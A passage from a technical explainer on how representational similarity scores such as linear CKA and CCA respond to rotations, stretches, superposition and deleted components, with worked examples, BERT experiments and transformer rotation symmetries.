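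Concepts that exclude each other and together cover all the examples can be swapped while CKA stays at 1, even if their directions in V have unequal lengths or unequal dot products. Suppose every text in the data set is in English, French or German, and these are the three concepts. Their centred columns in Z add up to zero, so adding the same vector to all three directions does not change X, which depends only on the differences between them. If the mean activations of the three languages form an equilateral triangle, swapping the languages in any way leaves CKA at 1.

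### More concepts than dimensions

A layer with p dimensions can have at most p linearly independent directions. If it represents more than p concepts (superposition), some concepts' directions are weighted sums of others. A linear map must preserve these sums, so CCA is no longer invariant to every reassignment of concepts to directions.

Suppose three uncorrelated concepts in the plane have directions v_A = (1, 0), v_B = (0, 1) and v_C = (1, 1), and eight examples cover all combinations of present and absent. Exchanging A and B swaps the coordinates and leaves C in place, so both scores stay at 1. A linear map that exchanged A and C would send (1, 0) to (1, 1) and (1, 1) to (1, 0). It would then send their difference, (0, 1), to (0, −1), reversing B's direction, so no linear map can exchange A and C while leaving B unchanged. If the network makes this exchange anyway, the canonical correlations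 are 1 and 1/3, the mean CCA is 0.67, and linear CKA is 0.70.

Friese and Ladisch (2014), in *Affine Symmetries of Orbit Polytopes*, a paper on the symmetries of geometric solids, prove the general rule. If the directions span the whole space, an invertible linear map can carry out a reassignment exactly when PWPᵀ = W, where

W = Vᵀ(VVᵀ)⁻¹V

CCA's condition is the same as CKA's, with W in place of G. W holds the dot products between the concept directions after a whitening step that makes VVᵀ the identity matrix. If there are as many concepts as dimensions, W is the identity matrix and every reassignment satisfies the condition. In the example above, the entry of W for A and B is −1/3 and the entry for B and C is 1/3, so swapping A and C changes W.

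When there are more concepts than dimensions, CCA can still miss every reassignment, but only if there is exactly one extra concept and the directions add up to zero. This is because, by an argument that Friese and Ladisch use, if every permutation of a set of distinct directions comes from a linear map, then the directions satisfy at most one linear equation, and all its coefficients are equal. Three directions of equal length in a plane, 120° apart, are an example. Reversing C in the example above gives another.

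CKA can be low even if two networks represent exactly the same concepts, when they represent many more concepts than they have dimensions. Liu and colleagues consider two networks that each assign random directions to the same n uncorrelated features in a layer of m neurons. The CKA between the two networks is about m/(m + n), or 0.09 for 1,000 features in 100 neurons. In simulations, pairs of networks that shared all their features sometimes scored lower than pairs that shared only some features but packed their features less tightly.

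The formula also gives 0.09 if one network keeps a fixed set of 1,000 random directions of equal length but reassigns them to concepts at random. If only two of the 1,000 concepts swap directions, CKA is about 0.996. With superposition, CKA is no longer exactly 1 after such a swap, but few people would notice the difference.

### How means and probe weights move

The tilt left concept A's direction unchanged but brought two examples close to the boundary of A's probe. This happened because an invertible linear map transforms means and probe weights differently. Under Y = XA, where the matrix A is unrelated to concept A, each activation vector x becomes Aᵀx. Averages and differences transform the same way, so a difference of means v becomes Aᵀv.

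A probe's weights w have to change so that the probe gives every example the same result as before. The new weights w′ must satisfy w′·(Aᵀx) = w·x for every x, which means that Aw′ = w. Therefore

v → Aᵀv and w → A⁻¹w

The dot product w·v, which is the gap between the two groups' means as the probe measures it, does not change.

For a rotation, the inverse and the transpose are the same matrix, so v and w turn together and the angle between them stays the same. Isotropic scaling changes only their lengths. Any other invertible map sends at least some vectors in different directions depending on whether they are means or weights. A map sends every vector in the same direction in both roles only if AAᵀ is a multiple of the identity matrix. Chan and colleagues use the same condition to separate the maps that leave linear CKA unchanged from those that generally change it.

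In the tilt with c = 0.9, A's difference of means stays along (1, 0), but its probe weights turn by 64°, to (1, −2.06). The negative second weight cancels the part of B that now appears in the first coordinate. For B, the difference of means turns by 64° and the probe weights keep their direction. Two researchers studying the same pair of layers could therefore disagree about which concept had rotated if one compared means and the other compared probe weights.

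A refitted probe ends up at A⁻¹w if the researcher computes it as Σ⁻¹θ, because the covariance matrix Σ becomes AᵀΣA and the difference of means θ becomes Aᵀθ. Logistic regression without a penalty on large weights also gives A⁻¹w, because its training loss depends only on the probe's outputs. Adding the usual penalty on the squared length of w does not change this result when A is a rotation. For other maps, A⁻¹w may be longer or shorter than w, so training with the penalty may settle on weights other than A⁻¹w.

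Neuroscientists encountered this difference when interpreting classifiers trained on brain recordings. In *On the interpretation of weight vectors of linear models in multivariate neuroimaging*, Haufe, Meinecke and colleagues (2013) call the direction in which a signal appears in the data its activation pattern, and the weights that extract the signal its filter. They show that when there are as many signals as recording channels, the matrix of patterns is the inverse transpose of the matrix of filters, which is why the two transform in opposite ways under a change of coordinates.

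*Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) applies these terms to language models and describes the filter as showing where a concept can be detected and the pattern as showing where it is. The paper also points out that in a sparse autoencoder, a network that learns to write each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, the encoder works as a set of filters and the decoder as a set of patterns. A change of coordinates that is not a rotation can therefore turn a feature's encoder and decoder vectors by different amounts.

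The output end of a language model has the same structure. The model scores each possible next token by taking the dot product of the context's vector and the token's vector. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) describes a change of coordinates that shifts the token vectors and multiplies them by a matrix, then multiplies the context vectors by the inverse transpose of that matrix. This preserves the dot products, except that the shift changes all of a context's scores by the same amount.

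These differences matter for the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that language models represent concepts as directions. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) concludes that this is a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they treat as the same. If layers that differ by any invertible map count as the same, the angle between two concepts is not a property of the layer, since such a map can change it to almost anything. If only rotated and rescaled copies count as the same, the angles between concepts are meaningful, but the direction of a single concept is not.

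### A random rotation in 4,096 dimensions

Real layers leave far more room for rotation than a plane does. Take a layer of 4,096 dimensions and apply an orthogonal transformation chosen uniformly at random. Linear CKA between the old layer and the new one is exactly 1. A given concept's new direction is equally likely to point anywhere, so its cosine with the old direction has the same distribution as one coordinate of a random vector of length 1. The squares of the 4,096 coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/4,096. Positive and negative values are equally likely, so the mean is 0, and the standard deviation is

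1/√4,096 = 1/64 ≈ 0.016

The concept typically ends up within about 1° of perpendicular to its old direction, and the chance that the cosine between the old and new directions falls outside ±0.1 is less than one in a billion. For the two Gaussian clouds with m = 2σ, the accuracy of a transferred probe typically falls from 98% to between 49% and 51%. A refitted probe would be as accurate as the original.

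Rotation also changes the individual coordinates. *Geometric Stability* introduces a score that measures how well the distances between examples computed from one random half of a layer's coordinates agree with those computed from the other half. Rotating one layer onto its own principal components lowered this score from 0.903 to almost zero, while CKA stayed at 1.000.

A random rotation preserves all the angles between concepts. Two concepts that had a cosine of 0.9 before the rotation still have it afterwards, although each is now almost perpendicular to its original direction. CKA is also 1 for a rotation in a single plane, which can turn one concept by 90° while leaving every direction in the other 4,094 dimensions unchanged.

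## What does a high score below 1 guarantee about one concept?

A linear CKA or mean CCA of 0.99 does not guarantee that a particular concept is still present in the second layer, for two reasons. Both scores are exactly invariant to rotation, however far it turns a concept. They also have low sensitivity, and erasing a concept often lowers them by only 0.01 or less. Real layers almost never score exactly 1, so low sensitivity matters in nearly every comparison.

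### How much each principal component counts

CKA weights principal components by their variances and CCA does not, as Kornblith and colleagues showed. To put this in formulas, let uᵢ be the values of X's i-th component on the n examples, scaled to length 1, and let λᵢ be its variance. Let vⱼ and κⱼ be the same for Y. Then

mean squared CCA = Σᵢⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / p

CKA = Σᵢⱼ λᵢκⱼ (uᵢ·vⱼ)² / (√Σᵢλᵢ² · √Σⱼκⱼ²)

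where p is the width of the narrower layer. Each (uᵢ·vⱼ)² is the squared correlation between one component of X and one of Y. If a component is the same in both layers, its weight in CKA is the square of its variance, so a component with ten times the variance counts a hundred times as much.

### Layers with 100 concepts

Suppose a layer has 100 uncorrelated directions, each carrying one concept, and we have unlimited examples. The second layer is a copy of the first, except that independent noise replaces some of the concepts, with the same variance as the concept it replaces. Each surviving concept correlates only with its own copy. If λ is the variance along a concept's direction, CKA is therefore the sum of λ² over the surviving concepts divided by the sum of λ² over all 100. Mean CCA is the share of concepts that survive.

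| Variances | Replaced with noise | Linear CKA | Mean CCA |
|---|---|---|---|
| One of 100, the rest 1 | The 99 small ones | 0.990 | 0.01 |
| One of 100, the rest 1 | The large one | 0.01 | 0.99 |
| All equal | Any one | 0.99 | 0.99 |

In the top row, CKA is 10,000/10,099, because the large direction contributes 100² and the other 99 contribute 1 each. CKA can therefore be 0.99 even when 99 of 100 concepts are lost. When the variances are equal, both scores can be 0.99 even when one concept is completely lost and a probe refitted for it would do no better than guessing.

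Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the same formula for the case where a single component is replaced. The formula closely matched the scores they computed on neural recordings from five experiments with monkeys.

We can then rotate the second layer without changing either score. For example, moving every concept to the next coordinate makes each remaining concept perpendicular to its old direction.

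Some changes that lower CKA sharply in a small layer barely lower it in a larger one. When two concepts with variances 9 and 1 exchanged both directions and lengths in a two-dimensional layer, CKA dropped to 0.22. If the layer also has one direction of variance 100 and 97 directions of variance 1, the same exchange leaves CKA at 0.994.

How high would a score have to be to rule out the complete loss of a concept? Suppose that component k alone carries the concept, and that no column of Y correlates with it. The closest that Y's Gram matrix can then come to X's is a copy of X's with component k deleted, which gives

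CKA ≤ √(1 − λₖ² / Σᵢλᵢ²)

With 100 equal variances, the CKA limit is 0.995, which is higher than the 0.99 in the table because deleting a component adds no noise to the second layer. For a concept of variance 1 next to one of variance 100, the limit is 0.99995. For the concept of variance 100, it is only 0.10, so any CKA above 0.10 shows some trace of that concept remains. For mean CCA, the limit is 1 − 1/p for two layers of equal width p without redundant columns, or 0.99976 for a width of 4,096. A score above the limit proves only that some linear trace survives, which may be weak.

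### What a high score says about probes

A high score does imply that linear probes on the two layers agree on average over random targets. In *What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information*, Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams (2024) take a target z, a list with one value per example, and fit the best linear readout of z separately in each layer, under a penalty that keeps the readout small. They then take the dot product of the two readouts' outputs and average it over random targets whose values are uncorrelated across examples. After normalization, this average is linear CKA if the penalty is on the squared length of the weights, and the mean squared canonical correlation if the penalty is on the variance of the readout's output.

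These readouts are closely related to the probes described earlier. If z is +1 for examples with a concept and −1 for those without it, the best weights point along the difference of means θ under CKA's penalty and along Σ⁻¹θ under CCA's.

But a real concept is a single target, and an average over targets can be high even when one of them fails completely. In the layer with 100 equal variances, the two readouts of the lost concept have a dot product of 0, while the readouts of the other 99 concepts agree perfectly. Harvey and colleagues also give formulas for the best and worst targets, which someone worried about a particular concept could use alongside the average.

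The result also assumes that the probe's weights are refitted in each layer. Two layers can agree on every readout even if each concept's direction has rotated by 90° between them. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) describes these scores as comparisons of linear readouts and adds that nobody intended them to show that two systems have the same internal mechanism.

### Deleting components from BERT

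Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) ran an early test of sensitivity on a trained language model in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*. They used BERT, a 2018 model whose base version has 12 layers of 768 neurons. Taking one layer at a time, they deleted its principal components, starting with the smallest, and compared what was left with the original. After each deletion, they also trained a new probe to tell positive from negative film reviews. They counted a deletion as detected by a score once that score exceeded the typical difference between BERT models trained from different random seeds.

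In the last layer, CKA did not detect the deletion until 97% of the components were gone, leaving about 23 of the 768. By then the probe's accuracy had dropped from 80% to 63% (guessing gives 50%). Projection-weighted CCA detected the deletion once about 55% of the components were gone, when accuracy was 75%. Orthogonal Procrustes distance, which measures how far apart two layers remain after the best rotation of one onto the other, detected it at about 85%, when accuracy was 70%.

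These thresholds depend on the baseline used for comparison as well as on the deletion. In a different test, a score should rate the same layer of two differently seeded models as fairly similar. Projection-weighted CCA did badly on this test, rating the two models' seventh layers as further apart than the first model's seventh layer and any of its other layers. CKA could distinguish the second model's seventh layer from the first model's layers 4 and 10.

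Ding and colleagues also ranked many BERT representations by their distance from a reference and by their difference from it in probe accuracy. When the representations differed in seed and number of deleted components, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.75 for CKA, 0.86 for Procrustes and 0.87 for projection-weighted CCA. When they differed in seed and depth, CKA had the highest correlation, at 0.905, and projection-weighted CCA the lowest, at 0.829.

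Cloos and colleagues later explained why CKA responds so little to small components by comparing it with normalized Bures similarity, which is the cosine between two layers' flattened matrices after the best rotation. Like CKA, this score doesn't change when a layer is rotated. However, it weights each component by its variance, while CKA uses the square of the variance. Losing the 99 small concepts in the table would therefore lower normalized Bures similarity to 0.50, but CKA only to 0.99.

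Cloos and colleagues also started from random noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its CKA with neural recordings. One set of recordings came from monkeys that had to attend to either the colour or the motion of dots. When CKA with these recordings was close to 1, the task was still harder to decode from the artificial data than from the recordings.

Conversely, deleting one large component can greatly lower the score. In *Geometric Stability*, removing the leading principal component lowered CKA to 0.27. For a single layer, the deletion formula implies that this component held about 93% of the sum of squared variances. Deleting all the other components instead would have left CKA at 0.96.

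### Changing CKA without changing accuracy

A low CKA is no proof that a concept has been lost, either. Davari, Horoi and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning*, studied what happens when some of the examples move together by the same vector while the rest stay put. As the distance grows, CKA between the old and new layers approaches

ρ/(1 − ρ) · ‖m‖²/E‖x‖² · √β

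where ρ is the share of examples that stay in place, m is their mean, E‖x‖² is the average squared length of all the examples, and β is the effective number of dimensions.

Davari and colleagues drew 10,000 points from each of two neighbouring cubes in 1,000 dimensions and moved one cube in a random direction. The points within each cube did not move relative to one another, but CKA soon fell below 0.2. The formula gives a limit of about 0.11.

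A single outlier can have an even larger effect. Moving one example is the same as moving all the others the opposite way, so ρ = 1/n. With 10,000 examples, 100 effective dimensions, and an outlier that started at a typical distance from the origin, the limit is 0.001. A transferred probe would still give the same answers on the other 9,999 examples.

But the drop in CKA can reflect a real change in the difference of means, θ. Suppose the concept is which cube a point comes from, and one cube moves 10 units perpendicular to the line between the two centres. In the plane of those two directions, θ turns by 84°, from (1.1, 0) to (1.1, 10). A probe that uses only the first coordinate works as well as before.

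Davari and colleagues also retrained an image classifier to produce whatever CKA values they wanted between its layers, while keeping its outputs close to the original's. They made the grid of scores resemble a Christmas tree and a goblin. The original network was 85.9% accurate, compared with 85.5% after they maximized the similarity between all layers and 85.4% after they minimized it. In the network with maximized similarity, they found that training had pushed part of one class away from the other images, much as in their theorem. The experiment shows that such results are possible, but because they optimized for them, it doesn't measure how often they occur in ordinary training.

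More recent papers have added other ways to lower the score:

- *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) reports that language models trained to have a lower CKA behaved almost the same as before. The CKA between their gradients, the vectors that training uses to adjust a network, stayed high.
- *Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that duplicating features can be enough to drive CKA towards zero. In a layer with 100 equal variances, adding more and more copies of one neuron lowers CKA towards 0.1, although the copies contain nothing new and CCA stays at 1.
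- *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) shows that strong, irrelevant noise can hide an otherwise identical representation. If the representation has k dimensions and there are P examples, CKA can fall to the order of √(k/P).

### Too few examples

All the values for 100 concepts assumed unlimited examples. With too few, both scores come out too high. CCA reaches 1 for any two full-rank layers once they are wide enough, as Kornblith and colleagues' theorem implies. CKA rises more gradually. For two unrelated layers of random numbers, with p neurons each and n examples, an approximation quoted by Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, reduces to

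CKA ≈ p / (p + n + 1)

At a width of 4,096, this is 0.80 for 1,000 examples and 0.29 for 10,000.

The inflation comes from the diagonal of the Gram matrix. Each diagonal entry is an example's squared length, which is always positive and grows in proportion to the width. Off-diagonal entries are sums of positive and negative terms that partly cancel, so they grow more slowly. In a very wide random layer, the diagonal dominates, and any two such Gram matrices look alike.

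Related layers also get inflated scores. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves that for two layers with a shared signal plus separate noise, CKA tends to 1 as the width grows with the number of examples fixed. Suppose the signal makes up half of each neuron's variance. With unlimited examples, CKA would be 0.25, but with 1,000 examples and 4,096 neurons it is about 0.85, only slightly above the 0.80 for unrelated layers.

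Debiased CKA corrects for this by setting the diagonals of both Gram matrices to zero and centring the remaining entries with adjusted divisors, so that the expected numerator is zero for unrelated layers. The score can then be slightly negative. Murphy and colleagues tested it by comparing brain scans of people looking at pictures with the layers of two image-recognition networks. When they shuffled the scans to break the match with the pictures, ordinary CKA barely changed, while debiased CKA fell to about zero. With the scans in the correct order, debiased CKA was positive for early visual areas.

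Debiasing does not help CKA detect lost or rotated concepts. Debiased CKA still depends only on the two Gram matrices, so rotations do not change it. It estimates the value CKA would have with unlimited examples, and that value can be 0.99 even after a concept has disappeared.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* offers a correction that also works for CCA. The correction shuffles the rows of one layer many times, takes the 95th percentile of the resulting scores as the new zero, and rescales so that a perfect score remains 1. But if the layers are so wide that CCA is 1 for every shuffle, the corrected score is 0 even for two identical layers.

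## If the network can undo a rotation, does the rotation matter?

A rotation does no harm if whatever reads the layer adjusts to it, as a newly trained probe does, but it can make a reader useless if that reader stays fixed, as a probe trained before the rotation does. Most published arguments about which changes a similarity score should ignore assume that the reader adjusts.

### The case for ignoring every invertible map

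The argument for CCA's invariance class comes from Raghu and colleagues, and Kornblith and colleagues restate it before disputing it. Suppose the next layer computes σ(XW + β), where W holds its weights, β its offsets, and σ is a nonlinearity. Replace X with XA and W with A⁻¹W. Then

(XA)(A⁻¹W) = XW

and the output is the same for every input. If a change makes no difference to what the network computes, the argument goes, a measure of similarity should ignore it.

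Cain (2026), in *Gauge Freedom and Metric Dependence in Neural Representation Spaces*, makes the same argument using the physics term "gauge freedom", which means a choice of description that no measurement can detect. Cain trained a small network to recognize handwritten digits, inserted an invertible matrix after the hidden layer, and put the inverse into the weights of the final classifier. Every prediction stayed the same, but the cosine similarity between two examples' activations changed by 0.13 on average, and a typical example kept only about eight of its ten nearest neighbours.

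The algebra is correct, but it applies only if W changes together with X. Cain changed both in the experiment. If a layer's activations rotate for some other reason, the next layer's weights may not change to compensate.

The earlier layers may also be unable to produce XA. A layer that ends in a ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, has no negative outputs, but XA usually contains some. Computing XA then requires adding a linear layer, which changes the network's architecture.

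### Why training is sensitive to stretching but not to rotation

Kornblith and colleagues reply that a network also has to learn its weights, and that an uneven stretch changes how it learns. For example, suppose a linear model with weights W is trained by gradient descent to predict targets Z from X. Each step subtracts a multiple of the gradient g = Xᵀ(XW − Z) from W.

A second model that starts on XA with weights A⁻¹W gives the same outputs as the first. To keep matching the first model, its weights would have to change by a multiple of A⁻¹g, but its gradient is Aᵀg. For a rotation, the two expressions are equal, so the models agree at every step. For isotropic scaling by c, they differ by a factor of c², which a different learning rate can offset. For any other A, the second model learns faster in some directions and slower in others.

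The effect can be large. If two uncorrelated coordinates have variances of 100 and 1, and the learning rate is set to fit the first in a single step, the error along the second takes 69 steps to halve.

For deeper networks, Kornblith and colleagues argue that if the initial weights come from a distribution with no preferred direction, training on rotated activations gives the same distribution of outcomes as training on the originals. They add that scale carries information, which CCA discards. Networks trained from different random weights develop similar large principal components. These components largely determine the distances between examples, which are useful in tasks such as transferring the style of one image to another.

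But this defence of rotation applies to networks that have not been trained yet, whose later weights can still adjust to it. After training, rotating the activations alone will usually change the output. The defence also assumes plain gradient descent, whereas language models usually train with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each weight's update separately and is therefore not invariant to rotation.

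### The layer-matching test

Kornblith and colleagues also tested the scores by training ten copies of a network from different random weights and checking whether each layer of one copy was most similar to the layer at the same depth in another. The table gives the percentage of correct matches for a 10-layer convolutional network (CNN) that classifies small images and a transformer encoder trained to translate English into German. The transformer has 12 sublayers, and the researchers read activations at several points in each.

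| Index | CNN | Transformer, output of the sublayer | Transformer, after adding it to the stream |
|---|---|---|---|
| CCA (mean) | 1.4 | 94.9 | 90.9 |
| CCA (mean squared) | 10.6 | 95.3 | 95.2 |
| SVCCA (mean) | 9.9 | 89.5 | 75.9 |
| SVCCA (mean squared) | 15.1 | 90.8 | 84.7 |
| PWCCA | 11.1 | 96.1 | 87.0 |
| Linear regression | 45.4 | 76.0 | 36.9 |
| Linear CKA | 99.3 | 86.0 | 73.6 |

On the CNN, linear CKA was almost perfect, while the CCA variants did about as well as guessing or worse (guessing among nine candidate layers would give 11%). On the transformer, plain CCA beat linear CKA at both points in the table and directly after layer normalization. Linear CKA did better only at the fourth point, after the learned rescaling that follows normalization (95.6% against 85.3%).

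Layer width may explain part of the difference. For unrelated layers, the mean squared canonical correlation is about p/n, where p is the width of the wider layer and n is the number of images, so a wide layer at the wrong depth can outscore a narrow one at the right depth. The CNN's first layer has 16 channels at 32 × 32 positions, or 16,384 activations per image, so with 50,000 images its width alone gives a score of about 0.33. The transformer's layers all have the same width, so none has this advantage.

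The test therefore favours CKA on one architecture and CCA on another. It also cannot show what a score loses by ignoring rotations. Networks that start from different random weights have no common coordinates, so a score sensitive to rotation would have had little chance of matching their layers.

### Objections to both scores

Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, doubt that rotations are the right class of transformations for a similarity measure to ignore. Shuffling pixels leaves CKA at 1, as with the scrambled layer described earlier, but destroys the spatial structure that a convolutional network relies on. Adding 1,000 coordinates of random noise to a layer lowers CKA, even though a later layer could ignore them.

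Their alternative is model stitching, which connects the early layers of one trained network to the later layers of another through a small trainable layer and measures how much accuracy the combination loses. The test does not detect differences that the stitching layer can undo. For convolutional networks, they used a layer that can mix channels but not positions, so it cannot undo a pixel shuffle. For 64 channels at 8 × 8 positions, such a layer has 4,096 weights, while a general linear map of the same activations has 16.8 million.

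By this test, networks trained from different random initial weights were similar even where CKA was near 0, with at most 3% more errors after stitching. But the stitching layer is trained to connect the two networks, so these results again apply to a reader that can adjust to the representation it receives.

Csiszárik, Kőrösi-Szabó and colleagues (2021), in *Similarity and Matching of Neural Network Representations*, consider later layers that stay fixed. Suppose a stitching layer maps one network's activations as close as possible to another's, as measured by CKA. Rotating the result leaves CKA unchanged, but most rotations would make the activations useless to the second network, because its later layers were trained to use particular directions.

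They argue this point without measuring it, but one of their baselines shows how much mismatched coordinates can hurt performance. They fed one trained network's activations directly into the later layers of another with the same architecture. The cross-entropy between the combined network's predictions and the second network's own predictions, where lower is better, averaged 6.99 for a 10-layer CNN and 4.69 for a 20-layer residual network. Assigning equal probability to all ten classes would have given 2.30. With a trained linear stitching layer in between, the combined networks came close to the original accuracy in most cases. In the later layers, a stitching layer restricted to rotations did as well as an unrestricted linear one when both were fitted to the activations alone.

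### How to rotate a transformer without changing its outputs

Transformers have a symmetry that makes the case for ignoring rotations much stronger. *SliceGPT* (Ashkboos, Gennari do Nascimento et al., 2024) shows that one can rotate the whole residual stream and adjust the weights so that the model computes exactly the same function.

The construction needs RMSNorm, the normalization step in many current language models. Before a block (an attention or feed-forward layer) reads the stream, RMSNorm divides the vector by its length, up to a constant. It also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, called a gain, but the next weight matrix can absorb the gains. Write N(x) for the division alone and choose any orthogonal matrix Q. Then:

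1. Multiply every token embedding by Q. The stream now starts at xQ instead of x.
2. A rotation does not change the length of a vector, so N(xQ) = N(x)Q.
3. Replace each block's input weights W_in with QᵀW_in. The block receives N(x)QQᵀW_in = N(x)W_in, the same numbers as before, and everything inside it proceeds unchanged.
4. Replace its output weights W_out with W_outQ, and rotate its output offsets too. If the block used to write z, it now writes zQ.
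5. The sum is xQ + zQ = (x + z)Q, so the stream is still the old one rotated by Q when the next block reads it.
6. Replace the final output matrix W_head with QᵀW_head, which cancels the last Q.

For example, if x = (3, 4) and a neuron has input weights (1, 0), normalization gives (0.6, 0.8) and the neuron receives 0.6. If Q swaps the coordinates, the stream holds (4, 3), which becomes (0.8, 0.6). The neuron's new weights are (0, 1), and it again receives 0.6.

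The rotated model gives the same probabilities for every text, and linear CKA between each of its layers and the same layer of the original model is 1. But if Q is a random rotation of 4,096 dimensions, a probe transferred from the original model would do little better than guessing.

In the rotated model, every layer is rotated by the same matrix Q. If a concept has direction u at one layer and v at another, its new directions are uQ and vQ. Rotation preserves dot products, (uQ)·(vQ) = u·v, so the cosine between the concept's directions at the two layers stays the same.

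Ashkboos and colleagues first planned to use one rotation for the whole model. Their aim was to delete the directions in which activations vary least, but they found that these directions differed from block to block. They therefore gave each block its own rotation, Q₁, Q₂ and so on. In a standard transformer this fails at the addition, because x arrives rotated by Qₗ₋₁ while the block's output needs Qₗ. The remedy is to insert a matrix into the skip connection, the path that carries the stream past the block:

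xQₗ₋₁(Qₗ₋₁ᵀQₗ) = xQₗ

The outputs are again identical, and so is linear CKA between any two layers, but the cosines between layers change. A concept that kept its direction from one block to the next could now have a cosine near 0 between those blocks. But *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) points out that the inserted matrix is a new operation that no change to the existing weights can replace. In an ordinary transformer, the skip connection passes the stream on unchanged, so all layers have to share one rotation.

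### Where the symmetry ends

The network can also undo isotropic scaling. If we multiply the embeddings and everything the blocks write by c, the normalization divides c out, apart from the effect of a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The network cannot undo an uneven stretch this way, because the stretch changes some vectors' lengths more than others'. For example, if we double the first coordinate, normalization still returns (1, 0) and (0, 1) to their original values, so a linear reader that restores them must leave every vector unchanged. But (0.71, 0.71) becomes (0.89, 0.45) after normalization, and that reader does not restore the original vector.

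Linear CKA is therefore invariant to exactly the changes that an RMSNorm transformer can absorb in its residual stream. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, 2025) describes the different changes that other parts of the model allow. The table compares these with the changes that CCA and linear CKA ignore.

| Part of the model | Changes that other weights can undo | Score with that class |
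|---|---|---|
| Residual stream with RMSNorm | Rotations and isotropic scaling | Linear CKA |
| Value vectors inside an attention head | Any invertible linear map | CCA |
| Feed-forward neurons with ReLU | Permutations and a positive scale for each neuron | Neither |
| Feed-forward neurons with GELU | Permutations | Neither |

Attention averages the value vectors (the vectors a head passes between tokens) and then multiplies the result by a matrix. Both steps are linear, so the matrix can absorb any A⁻¹. Feed-forward neurons differ because each applies a nonlinearity to its own coordinate. For example, ReLU turns (1, −1) into (1, 0). If we first rotate (1, −1) by 45°, we get (1.41, 0), which ReLU doesn't change, so rotating back gives (1, −1) instead of (1, 0). No later weight matrix can correct this difference for all inputs. Rescaling is still possible with ReLU, because doubling its input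 doubles its output, but not with GELU, a smooth function similar to ReLU.

CCA and CKA are both invariant to some changes in feed-forward neurons that would break the network. An individual feed-forward neuron is a meaningful unit in a way that a single coordinate of the residual stream may not be.

LayerNorm, which many older transformers use, also breaks the stream's rotational symmetry, because it first subtracts the mean of a vector's coordinates. As *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains, this singles out one direction, the vector whose coordinates are all 1. A rotation commutes with the subtraction only if it maps that vector to itself or its negative. Ashkboos and colleagues avoid this problem by moving the subtraction into the matrices that write to the stream. The resulting model uses RMSNorm and produces the same outputs.

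However, the converted model can respond differently to further training. According to *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning*, fine-tuning can add a component along the all-ones direction, which the original LayerNorm would have removed but the new RMSNorm keeps. The paper also describes a design without such a remedy, in which some models normalize a block's output and multiply it by gains just before adding it to the stream. Those gains act on individual coordinates, and no later matrix can absorb them without affecting the rest of the stream.

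### Do trained models prefer certain axes?

Training may favour some coordinates even if the model would work equally well in any rotation of them. The evidence is indirect. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates a language model before running it with 4-bit numbers, and its subtitle describes the result as "outlier-free", meaning that no coordinate has much larger values than the rest. A rotation could not remove outliers if the residual stream had no preferred axes, because the stream's statistics would then be the same in any coordinates.

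Suppose one of 4,096 coordinates is 100 and the others are about 1 or −1. Four bits allow 16 levels. If these are evenly spaced from −100 to 100, they are more than 13 apart, which is too coarse to represent the small coordinates accurately. A random rotation spreads the large value over all the coordinates, which then have a typical size of 1.9.

Adam's separate update for each weight could produce such axes, and so could the separate normalization gain for each coordinate. But a few very large coordinates do not show that concepts such as truth or sentiment lie along the axes.

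### Do equal outputs imply similar representations?

The rotated transformer shows that two models can have identical outputs and completely different concept directions. A theorem in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) limits how much their representations can differ at the final layer. It applies to models that score each label, or each possible next token, by the dot product of an input's vector and the label's vector. If two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their input vectors differ only by an invertible linear map.

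The theorem requires the vectors of at least one model to vary in every dimension, both for inputs and for labels. This is plausible for a language model with far more tokens than dimensions, but it fails for a ten-class image classifier with 64 dimensions. Where the condition holds, the theorem supports CCA's invariance class, because mean CCA between the two models is 1 while linear CKA may be lower.

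No such guarantee exists for nearly equal outputs. Nielsen and colleagues construct two models whose inputs form one cluster per label. The clusters come in a different order in the second model, which changes each label's neighbours, and no linear map turns one arrangement into the other. Both models favour the right label. As the label vectors get longer, the probabilities of all the other labels approach zero in both models, so the outputs converge even though the clusters stay where they are. When the researchers increased the length from 3 to 18, the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, fell from 0.89 to 0.0001, while mean CCA never rose above 0.001.

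Something similar happened in image classifiers with a two-dimensional final layer. In one, the trucks lay between the cars and the ships, and in another between the cars and the horses. Mean CCA between the two was 0.55, although their test losses were almost equal (1.19 and 1.18). The pair shows that equally good models can arrange their classes differently. But their outputs were not nearly equal, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, higher than at the start of the constructed series.

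A follow-up, *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity*, proves that similar representations are guaranteed if the models are close in their logits, the scores that a model converts into probabilities. KL divergence gives almost no weight to labels to which both models assign very low probability, but the logits for those labels can still differ greatly.

### Refitted readers and fixed readers

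Whether a rotation matters depends largely on what reads the layer. A refitted probe works as well on a rotated layer as on the original.

The choice between CKA and CCA then depends on what such a reader has to pay for. The two penalties from which Harvey and colleagues derive the scores are special cases of one cost:

cost = a · (variance of the output) + b · (squared length of the weights)

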